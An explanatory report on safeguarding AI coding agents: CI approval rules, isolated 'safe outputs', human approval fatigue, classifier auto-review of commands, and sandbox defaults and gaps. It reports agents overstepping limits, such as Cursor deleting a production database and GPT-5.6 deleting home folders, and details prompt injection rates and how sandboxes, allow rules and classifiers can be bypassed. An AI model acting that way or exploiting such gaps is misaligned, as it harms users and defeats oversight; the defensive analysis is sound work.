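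Of the 365 projects with compiled workflows, 108 (29.6%) took the instructions for at least one workflow from another repository. This saves work, and a widely used workflow may be better than one a team writes quickly for itself. But the other repository's owner can change the instructions, and a project that updates and recompiles gets the new version. Khelifi and colleagues advise projects to treat shared instructions like any other outside dependency, by recording the exact version they use and checking what has changed before they recompile. Comparing line counts isn't enough, because about a third of the edits that changed a file's content left its line count the same.

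The histories end in August 2026, before general availability, so these projects are early adopters. Later users may write less careful instructions or copy better examples.

### Why CI runs code before anyone has reviewed it

When an agent opens a pull request, the project's ordinary CI may start as a second job. It runs the new code before anyone reviews it, so that reviewers don't have to read code that doesn't work. If people had to review the change before every CI run, they would also have to read it again after each correction.

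Running CI first works well as long as the CI job can't do much harm. GitHub gives the job a token for acting on the repository. GitHub warns that an action, a reusable step that often comes from outside developers, can use this token even if the workflow doesn't pass it to the action. Teams can limit the token for each job, for example to reading code and writing issues. The job may also have secrets, such as the password for a test database or a key for publishing packages. A pull request can change the program, the tests, the build file and the workflow itself, so its author can strongly influence what the job does with the token and any secrets.

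Open-source projects faced this problem long before agents, because anyone can propose a change to them. Outside contributors work on a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub (2021) explained that CI on pull requests from forks of public repositories runs with a read-only token and no secrets, so an outsider's code still runs but can steal or change little.

Without write access, however, CI couldn't do harmless chores such as labeling a stranger's pull request. GitHub therefore added another trigger that grants more access but runs the project's existing workflow and code instead of the proposed version. This is safe only if the workflow never executes the proposed change.

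Preventing CI from running also means losing its test results. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, by Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), examined 9,427 pull requests from four coding agents, with data up to August 2025. Developers with less experience of a project were more likely than its core contributors to merge an agent's work without running any checks. The study doesn't establish why no checks ran, and some projects may have had none. But a team that blocks CI because it distrusts an agent's code gains very little if it then merges the code anyway.

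### When a person must approve the run

GitHub holds back CI on some pull requests until a person with write access approves the run. Whether a pull request needs approval depends on which account opened it, and GitHub changed two parts of this rule in 2026.

| Who opened the pull request | What CI needs before it runs | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Approval, by default | Since March, administrators can turn the requirement off |
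| github-actions[bot], the account that workflows commonly use | Approval | Until June, CI could not run at all |
| An outside contributor, from a fork | Sometimes approval, depending on the project's settings | None |
| A team member, or a local agent using that person's account | Normally nothing | None |

GitHub requires approval before Copilot's code runs, similar to the approval that GitHub (2021) introduced for first-time contributors to open-source projects. Copilot poses a greater risk than these contributors because it pushes to a branch of the repository itself, where workflows may have the team's secrets. An outside contributor's code on a public project runs without secrets even after approval. GitHub warns that if administrators drop the approval requirement for Copilot, its unreviewed code may obtain those secrets or gain write access to the repository.

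The June change went in the other direction. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) explains that people sometimes accidentally merged the bot's pull requests without a CI run, because CI couldn't run on them. Now a person can start it. This is an improvement because the old rule protected the secrets only during the test run. After an accidental merge, untested code was in the shared branch and could run with whatever access that branch's workflows had.

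Before approving, the person should read the diff. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to look especially for changes to workflow files, and GitHub gives the same advice for Copilot. This advice is good but too narrow. If CI runs the build file or a test fixture, changing that file can have the same effect as changing the workflow, as the make example showed.

Code can also run before anyone approves it. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), the agent runs the project's tests while it works, before it asks for a review. The approval button determines whether the code may run again in CI, with CI's credentials. Requiring approval is still worthwhile if CI has a publishing key that the agent's own environment lacks. If neither environment has anything valuable, approval adds little except delay, and turning it off is reasonable.

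None of this applied to Ana's agent, because it pushed from her account. GitHub treated the push as hers, and CI started at once. If Copilot had pushed the same 20 lines, CI would not have started until someone clicked to approve it. A team that relies on this approval therefore needs to know how its agents log in as well as which agents it uses.

GitHub notes that an issue or pull request opened by one automation could trigger another. The approval rule stops ordinary CI workflows from running automatically in such a chain, but it applies only to those workflows, so a team should still check which of its automations can trigger each other.

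### Keeping secrets and write access away from the agent

An approval depends on somebody reading carefully. The other defenses limit what the job can do if nobody does. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the design of Agentic Workflows, which starts from the assumption that the agent will try to read, change and send things it shouldn't. If Ana's team used the tool to investigate date bugs, a run would go like this:

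1. The Lisbon office opens an issue, and GitHub starts a job on a virtual machine.
2. The agent starts in a container with a firewall. It can read the repository, but it has no secrets. Even the key it needs to use its language model is in a separate container, which forwards the agent's requests.
3. The agent investigates, edits its copy of the code and runs tests. When it asks to open a pull request, the system stores the request and does nothing yet.
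4. The agent exits. Software then checks whether the settings permit pull requests, whether the agent has asked for too many, and whether the text contains secrets or unwanted links. A further job scans the proposed changes for threats.
5. If the request passes, a separate job with write permission opens the pull request.

GitHub calls the permitted requests "safe outputs". The agent never has write access, so it can't delete a branch even if it follows a planted instruction to do so. It also couldn't have deleted a production database, as Cursor did at PocketOS, unless someone had given it the token.

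The agent has stopped by the time the write job starts, so it can't react to the checks. This matters because a running agent can try one approach after another, and *Under the hood* describes agents as having a surprisingly large collection of tricks for completing their tasks. GitHub also logs network traffic, requests to the model and tool calls, so the team can investigate later.

Restricting an agent's access makes some tasks harder. An agent without the test database password can't run tests that need the database. The team could supply a throwaway database with invented invoices, which takes some work but leaves the agent nothing worth stealing. Giving the agent the password is quicker but removes much of the benefit of restricting access. An agent is also of little use if it can't run compilers and other tools, so GitHub gives it read-only access to the virtual machine's files, hides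 selected folders, and lets it write only where its work requires.

These checks don't establish that a change is correct. A fix that reads every Lisbon date correctly but misreads every American one would pass, because it contains no secret, stays within the limit of one pull request and doesn't look like an attack. GitHub's article explains the design but gives no figures on how often the checks catch harmful changes or block good ones. The main argument for the design is that the agent can't leak secrets because it has no access to them.

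Projects can also weaken the protections through their own settings. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that a team adds. The labeling workflow from kubestellar/console has both a safe output limited to three labels and direct permission to write to issues. The three-label limit would not apply to any step that used the direct permission.

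## Approval before each command

A developer who is at the keyboard can check an agent's commands one at a time, as Ana could have done in manual mode. Clicking "approve" is easy, however, and a click gives a person real control over a command only if four things are true:

1. They see the action that is about to run.
2. They understand what it will do.
3. They have the authority to allow it.
4. They could refuse it in practice.

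### Seeing the command

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the real share is probably higher. One interviewee who reads the requests called it exhausting. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

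Developers who review code carefully may still approve commands without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 61% could include developers who study every deletion but approve file reads without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The survey doesn't explain why, but perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

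Both surveys recruited mainly or partly through social media and rely on self-reports, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. But both found that many users approve commands they haven't read properly.

### Understanding what it will do

Reading the approval prompt may not be enough to know what a command will do, because the prompt normally shows the command but not the files its effects may depend on, such as the makefile used by `make clean`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. Some of these prompts contained a long command that was hard to interpret, and others a short, ordinary-looking command that ran a script.

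Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a better approval prompt would help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Each volunteer used one of four prompts, and half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. The agent asks to send the auditor a report, and the recipient and file name look right, but the agent has built the file from raw invoice rows.

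| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

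Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the facts around the consequence may also have helped, but the study had only 20 people per prompt, too few to be sure.

Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took twice as long to decide as with the plain prompt. Fifty decisions at 33 seconds each take almost 28 minutes. Few developers would spend that long approving commands for a single task, particularly when nearly every command is harmless. The volunteers had more reason to read closely, because half of the requests they saw were harmful.

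### Authority and refusal

A permission prompt goes to whoever is using the agent, even if that person lacks the authority to approve the command. A developer can allow a command that changes her own files, but she probably can't decide alone to delete invoices that the finance department needs. The prompt would look much the same in both cases, and if her credentials worked, her approval would let the deletion run. GitHub's deployment approvals handle this better because the team names the people who may give them.

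Some harnesses let an organization take certain decisions away from the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard deny" rules for auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands. The classifier never approves an action covered by these rules, even if the user asks for it, and organizations can add their own rules. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can override the denial of a specific action for one retry. The software reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the organization's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

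A developer can always refuse a command at the approval prompt, but doing so interrupts the work and may require them to suggest another way to do it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared runtime approval in 15 systems and found that most products request approval for single commands or calls. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit an action before approving it, which makes disagreeing easier. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If Ana refuses a command that empties a table, she should be able to tell the agent whether she objects to that command or to emptying the table at all.

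Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to act. Plans are easier to judge because they describe the work in terms the developer already uses, and rejecting one wastes little work because the agent usually hasn't done much yet. The 39% rate suggests that people read plans, though many of them presumably reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they see danger in it. Approving a plan still leaves open which commands the agent will use to carry it out, so it can't replace a check on the commands.

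### What a 97% approval rate means

Since Gumbley and Ryan warned of approval fatigue, companies have published figures on how people answer permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, up from the 93% that Anthropic gave in March 2026. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a 97.1% approval rate for one week's use of the command-line version of Amazon's coding agent.

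A high approval rate doesn't show that users click reflexively, though Anthropic may be right in concluding that many do. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of commands. OpenAI's software reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. As long as most commands are safe, the approval rate will be high whether the approver is careful, careless or absent. To tell these cases apart, someone has to slip in a command that a careful person would refuse.

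### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier.

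The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The full breakdown follows from the totals that Anthropic published.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Here, people caught six of the 116 cases that the classifier missed, or about 5%. A person clicking through ordinary prompts would therefore have added very little to the classifier, although someone who saw only a few doubtful cases might pay more attention.

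The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways other than tiredness.

Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions might bring the share they reject back up to 17%, which would still be poor protection for a database.

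### Objections to the study

Anthropic makes the classifier and published these results when it announced that the classifier would become the default. It also decided which commands were clearly dangerous. If it chose commands that resemble those it had used to develop the classifier, the classifier would look better than it is. This objection mostly affects the 89% catch rate, because a favorable choice of commands would not make people approve them. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier beats constant prompting, but notes that it still missed 11% and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

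The test setting is another reason to doubt the 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would not lose months of work if a command deleted a folder. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful than usual.

Two other experiments, the study by Hossain and colleagues and one by Yan (2026), are useful here because their participants also had nothing to lose. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling.

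| Experiment | Participants | Harmful or excessive requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session, among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The lack of consequences can't be the only reason Anthropic's testers did badly, because the other two groups also faced none and did much better. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the sessions in that study were short, and unwanted actions were common. Anthropic's testers saw shell commands, nearly all of them routine.

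As in Anthropic's study, developers in real coding sessions see commands rather than descriptions, and dangerous commands are rare. So although 13.6% may be too low for someone protecting their own work, 59.6% is probably much too high for a developer who has been approving commands all afternoon.

Anthropic also looked at real use, where people did have something to lose. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that share data for this purpose. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those working on production systems, where mistakes can do more harm, may deliberately choose manual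 approval. The result agrees with the experiment, but it can't show that the classifier caused the difference.

### Allow rules and sessions without prompts

Many users never see the prompts, because Claude Code and other harnesses let them write allow rules, which let commands of a given form run without a prompt. A rule often specifies how a command begins. If Ana allows the exact command that runs her team's tests, the agent can run the tests freely but must still ask about other commands. If she allows every command that starts the Python interpreter, she has approved in advance any Python program the agent might write, including the 25-line script.

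As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, which it considers almost the same thing. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who writes a rule writes a very broad one, and if they are shares of rule writers, about half do. Either way, the rules don't mainly reflect careful decisions about individual commands.

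Others turn the prompts off. About 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the harness to stop asking about a shell command. In the Kiro sample, Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of sessions started with every tool trusted.

Auto-approval played a part in 80 of the 290 incidents (28%) in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. That is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts, so we would expect a similar figure even if skipping prompts did not cause accidents. The comparison is rough because the reports cover different users and perhaps different products. The reports do show that people turn prompts off because they can otherwise face hundreds in one session.

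Yan tested simple rules, set in advance, as an alternative to a prompt for every action. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants each set four rules: one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The assistant then asked them about most of the excessive actions, and they approved two-thirds of those. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had a prompt for everything.

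The experiment doesn't establish why the group with rules did worse. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that the system had already filtered out the bad requests. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision. Developers' rules often have the opposite problem, deciding far more than the developers have thought about.

### Approval by software

AI companies now offer a third option between answering every prompt and turning prompts off, in which software approves most commands. Claude Code, Codex and Kiro all do this in roughly the same way:

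1. Fixed rules settle the easy cases. They allow actions such as reading a file, and may forbid others outright.
2. A language model judges the actions that the rules leave open, taking into account what the user asked for.
3. The harness runs the action if the model approves it. If the model refuses, the agent usually gets the reason and can look for a safer way.
4. After repeated refusals, the harness stops the agent or goes back to asking the user.

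Fixed rules are quick and predictable, but they can't account for whether the user wanted a folder deleted. A model can take the request into account, though it will sometimes be wrong. The products differ in how they split these decisions between rules and a model.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model judges | Actions that fixed rules don't allow | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Actions that no rule covers |
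| After repeated refusals | Asks the user, after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn, after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | Asks the user, after 3 steps in a row |
| On by default | On most individual and team plans | No | No |

The model that reviews an action is separate from the agent that proposes it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenAI trains the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat a refusal as another obstacle. The reviewer's only task is to decide whether an action should run. Anthropic goes further by withholding the agent's explanations from its classifier, so that a persuasive justification can't influence the decision.

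Broad allow rules could bypass this review, because a command that a rule already allows never reaches the classifier. Claude Code therefore ignores the rules it recognizes as too broad while the classifier is on, and restores them when the user changes mode. OpenAI advises Codex users to write narrow rules, such as one for a particular test command.

Automatic approval also greatly reduces the number of interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 would each have produced a prompt in manual mode. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked, so a person had three decisions to make instead of 720.

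### How often the software is wrong

An approver can err by blocking a harmless action, which wastes time, or by allowing a dangerous one. Anthropic measured both kinds of error in March 2026, and Trębacz and colleagues published roughly corresponding figures for Codex in April.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by employees | 0.9% of employees' requests to leave the sandbox |
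| Excessive actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of invented ones |

The table can't show which product is safer, because Anthropic's 0.4% covers all tool calls, most of which were easy to allow, while OpenAI's 0.9% covers only requests that already needed approval. Real excessive actions may also be harder to recognize than invented ones.

Anthropic's figures depend on how strict it chose to make the classifier. A fast first check blocks anything that looks suspicious, and a slower second check reconsiders those blocks. The fast check alone would miss only 6.6% of the excessive actions, but it would block 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Accepting more danger for far fewer interruptions is defensible if users would otherwise turn the checks off.

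Suppose a team's agents run 10,000 commands in a month, and ten of them are dangerous. The expected results would be:

| Approver | Harmless commands blocked | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier, March rates | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Its fast check alone | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| People, at the testers' average rate | Unknown | 1.4 | 8.6 |
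| People, at the rate after 50 prompts | Unknown | 0.5 | 9.5 |

With the full classifier, about 40 of the 48 blocked commands would be harmless. Wrongly blocking them matters little, because the agent can usually find another way. The 1.7 dangerous commands expected to run matter more. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten dangerous commands gets through is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. The classifier would prevent most of the accidents in such a month but would be unlikely to prevent all of them.

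These numbers illustrate the arithmetic but don't predict what a team will experience, because the rates come from different test sets. The 0.4% comes from ordinary work by Anthropic's employees, the 17% from 52 excessive actions, and the testers' rates from planted commands. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which would let one to three of the ten through. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. In the August study the classifier missed only 11%, but those commands were meant to be obvious.

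I assumed the share of dangerous commands, and the results depend heavily on it. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous instead of ten, the classifier would still block about 40 harmless ones, and 98% of its blocks would be mistakes. A developer who had seen only mistaken blocks might reasonably decide that the classifier was useless, even if it would have stopped the next dangerous command.

Anthropic reports that it also had an outside AI safety company, Apollo Research, test the classifier with artificial attacks built to expose its weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Because Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult, the 7% figure is a poor guide to the miss rate in ordinary work.

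Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection in July 2026 and found that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. That is an excellent result for the product as a whole, but it reveals little about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks off. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with the software reviewer and 19.03% with full access. That difference can't all be attributed to the reviewer, because full access also removes the sandbox. OpenAI has released a new version of the reviewer since the test.

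The text of a command may not reveal its effect, whether a classifier or a person reviews it. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that when an approver judged the observed effects of a trial run, harm remained in 6.7% of tasks on one benchmark and 7.8% on another, compared with at least 14.8% and 62.7% for existing systems that judged text.

### Where a person's approval still helps

The testers failed to notice one bad command among dozens of good ones. That is a different task from studying a single command they know to be risky, so the result doesn't show that people can't judge commands. Anthropic wrote in March that its classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. After the August study, the company still recommended that users review changes to production systems themselves.

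Asking people fewer questions may let them consider each one more carefully. Giri and Raina report that in a one-week sample of use inside Amazon, Kiro's rules decided around 70% of actions and its model reviewed the rest, passing about 2% of those to the user. That is about 60 questions per 10,000 actions, compared with 1,580 at the rate Kiro's command-line users previously got prompts. The two samples cover different users, so the real reduction may be smaller. The design depends on people reading the remaining questions more carefully, but Giri and Raina don't report whether they do.

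Ana could apply the same idea by hand. She doesn't need a prompt before the agent reads the parsing function or prints a dozen dates. She should get one before it changes anything in the invoice database, and the prompt should include the database's name. She may well read it if it is the only prompt she gets that day.

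## Limiting what running code can reach

Confinement limits the damage code can do without requiring anyone to judge whether the code is safe. A prompt before each change to the invoice database helps Ana only if the harness can detect which commands will change it, and a build or test command may do so without naming a database. If the agent's commands cannot connect to the database, nobody has to identify the dangerous one.

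Anthropic explains that Claude Code decides whether to allow a command by checking its text before it runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox during the run. The sandbox's limits therefore hold even when a command does more than its name suggests. *Sandboxing*, from the code editor maker Zed, adds that these limits don't depend on the agent following instructions. When GPT-5.6 deleted users' home folders in July, most of the users in the cases OpenAI investigated had no sandbox on. A sandbox that allowed writes only in the project folder would have blocked deletions anywhere else, regardless of why the model attempted them.

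But a sandbox doesn't prevent harm within its limits. The version of `make clean` that deletes a project's source code acts only inside the project folder, where an agent normally needs write access. Wu and colleagues, who devised that example, note that most of the harms in their tests would never reach Codex's software reviewer, because it checks only requests to leave the sandbox.

### What each kind of limit separates

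The lightest sandboxes use restrictions built into the operating system. The command runs on the user's machine under the user's account, but the system blocks it from opening certain files or connections. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use a macOS feature called Seatbelt for this, and similar features on Linux. These sandboxes work with the tools already on the machine, so they suit everyday development.

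A container gives the code its own file system, so the code can reach only the files in the container and any folders the user connects to it. The container still shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or a connection. A flaw in the kernel could let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. Neither protects the user's home folder if the user has connected that folder to it.

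Network limits control where code can send data and where it can fetch data from. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a command has no network connection of its own. It has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each site against a list. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it doesn't check the data itself.

| Limit | What it separates | What stays shared |
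|---|---|---|
| Operating system restrictions | Permitted files and connections from the user's other ones | The user's account, the kernel and the real project files |
| Container | The code's file system from the host's | The kernel, and any folders the user connects |
| Virtual machine | The code's whole operating system from the host's | The physical machine, and any folders or networks the user connects |
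| Network limits | Permitted sites from the rest of the internet | Whatever the code can do on the permitted sites |
| Short-lived credentials | A stolen password or token from its future use | All the access it gives until it expires |

If a token expires after an hour, someone who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. Expiry doesn't stop an agent from using the token to delete a database while it is still valid, since that can take only a few seconds.

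A sandbox limits only the parts of the agent that run inside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's file tools or the helper programs that connect it to outside services. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* describes running the whole agent inside a container or a similar boundary, so that these are covered too. GitLab's local agents limit file tools to the project but do not limit shell commands in the same way.

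### What the main agents do by default

The settings below come from Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, as they stood between June and November 2026. They apply to agents on the developer's own machine.

| Agent | Sandbox | Where sandboxed commands can write | Network inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
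| Codex | On | The project and temporary folders, but not the project's version history | Off |
| Claude Code | Off | The project and a temporary folder | Closed, except for sites that the user or the classifier approves |
| Cursor | On in the recommended mode | The project and temporary folders | Common package sites and the user's own list |
| GitHub Copilot app | Off | The project | Open |

An agent that "has a sandbox" may still run code with the sandbox off or with open internet access. In Claude Code and the Copilot app, the sandbox is off unless the user turns it on or an administrator requires it. Even with Copilot's sandbox on, commands can connect to any site on the internet by default. GitHub chose this default so that common tasks, such as installing packages and pushing a branch, keep working.

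Reading is less restricted than writing. By default, Claude Code and Cursor let sandboxed commands read files outside the project, including files that contain credentials in Claude Code's case. Since October, Cursor has offered a stricter setting that limits reading to the project. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. A hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys if the network were unrestricted, or tamper with the system to gain network access if files were unrestricted. Claude Code's broad read access is therefore less dangerous while its network is closed, and the danger grows with each site the user allows.

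A sandbox may also fail to start, for instance if a required program is missing. Claude Code then runs the commands without a sandbox, as it always does on Windows unless the user runs it inside Windows Subsystem for Linux. The Copilot app instead refuses to run the command. Refusing is safer, because a user who turned the sandbox on will assume it is working. Claude Code has a setting that makes it refuse too, and anyone who relies on the sandbox should turn it on.

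Even a working sandbox usually has a way for commands to run outside it. If the sandbox in Claude Code or Cursor blocks a command, the agent can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, this happens without a prompt if the command matches an allow rule, so a user who allowed all Python commands to avoid interruptions has also allowed any Python program to run outside the sandbox. Users can turn off these retries.

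Hosted agents have different defaults. Codex's cloud version prepares the container with network access and any passwords the user has supplied, then removes the passwords. The agent then works offline unless the user allows internet access. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works behind a firewall that allows access to the main package registries. GitHub warns that the firewall covers only programs the agent starts through its shell tool, and that a sophisticated attack may get past it. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds the address and the command that made it to the pull request, so a reviewer sees some of what ran as well as what changed. Each Cursor cloud agent runs on its own machine and never asks for approval.

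### Ark, a small design

Ark, Valente's research agent, is small enough to show how several limits work together.

1. Ark copies the project to a temporary folder and works only on the copy.
2. The model can request five actions: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish by proposing a patch. The file tools refuse any location outside the copy.
3. The test action always starts the same program, pytest, and the model can't change the command.
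4. When the model proposes a patch, Ark checks that it fits the existing files and shows it to the user.
5. If the user agrees, Ark applies the patch to the copy, and usually runs the tests again.

In this design, the user can read everything the model has written before any of it runs, whereas Ana's agent ran its code first and showed it to a colleague afterward. The drawback is that Ark's model can't run a 25-line script to see how the parser treats a dozen dates, or install a second parser to compare. It would have to work out the answer from the source code and the project's existing tests.

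Ark's limits did little to hinder it in Valente's ten tasks. Ark solved eight and failed two because its changes were incomplete. One patch raised the wrong kind of error, and another renamed a function without updating every file that used it. But Valente deliberately built the tasks without databases, network connections or outside frameworks, so Ark's limits had little to obstruct.

Ark checks the locations that the model gives to its file tools, but it runs pytest in the user's ordinary shell, without a sandbox, so a test can open any file that the user can. If Ana ran Ark on the billing program, the fixture that empties the invoice table would still connect to the database set in her environment variable, because Ark copies the project's files but not its database. GitHub similarly warns that working trees, the separate copies of a project that let several agents work at once, keep the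 agents' edits apart but don't restrict what a command can access elsewhere on the machine. Ark would be much safer if it ran pytest inside an operating system sandbox with no network access.

### "Sandboxed code needs no approval"

Several products act on the idea that code in a sandbox doesn't need approval. Claude Code's sandbox has a mode that runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt, and Docker's sandbox starts Cursor with approval prompts off. The reasoning is roughly this:

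1. Code in the sandbox can't affect anything outside it.
2. The sandbox contains nothing worth protecting.
3. Nothing made in the sandbox runs outside it until someone has checked it.
4. Therefore, nobody has to approve the code before it runs.

OpenAI's HumanEval experiment came close to meeting all three conditions, since the programs ran behind a firewall without passwords and the researchers wanted only to know which ones passed. When the conditions hold, dropping approval sacrifices very little safety, because tired people approve many dangerous commands anyway. Everyday programming tends to break the conditions, as three ordinary cases show.

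### A task that needs the network

Ana's agent needed to download a second date-parsing package. In Codex's default sandbox, the download would fail until someone approved it. Cursor would allow it because its built-in allowlist includes the main Python registry.

Once code can connect to a site, it can affect things outside the sandbox. A package registry is fairly safe because most of the data flows inward, but other sites carry data in both directions. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to let data leak, because permission for the site covers everything that anyone keeps there. Cursor's default allowlist includes github.com, google.com and other large sites. The list is convenient and blocks unknown servers that a malicious package might contact, but it doesn't isolate the code as fully as the word "sandbox" suggests.

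Codex's cloud version handles this better by downloading the packages before the agent starts. That works when the team knows in advance what the task will need. Ana's agent selected the second parser halfway through the task, when under this setup it would have been offline and unable to download it.

Claude Code is more flexible about site access in sessions where the classifier checks commands. The agent lists the sites a command needs, the classifier reviews the list together with the command, and only that command can reach those sites. This keeps access narrow but still relies on approval, because someone or something has to judge whether the destination makes sense for the task.

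Databases are harder still, because most database programs don't use the proxy and so can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to a permitted address. Ana could exempt the test command from the sandbox, but then the tests and everything they call would run with her full access. A better solution is to have the command start a temporary database inside the sandbox and fill it with invented invoices. On Linux this works with the default settings, because a sandboxed command can connect to servers it started itself.

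### A credential inside the sandbox

When Ana's agent ran its script, the script inherited the password for the test database. A sandbox doesn't necessarily prevent this. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so sandboxed commands can read every password file and environment variable that the user hasn't listed as off-limits. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own login.

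One remedy is to keep the real credential outside the sandbox. In Copilot's command-line tool, a sandboxed command that uses Git gets a placeholder instead of the user's token. A proxy substitutes the real token in outgoing requests only if they are going to the right server and repository. Code in the sandbox can push a branch, but it can't print the token or send it to anyone. Claude Code can do the same for credentials that the user lists, and Docker keeps Cursor's login on the host.

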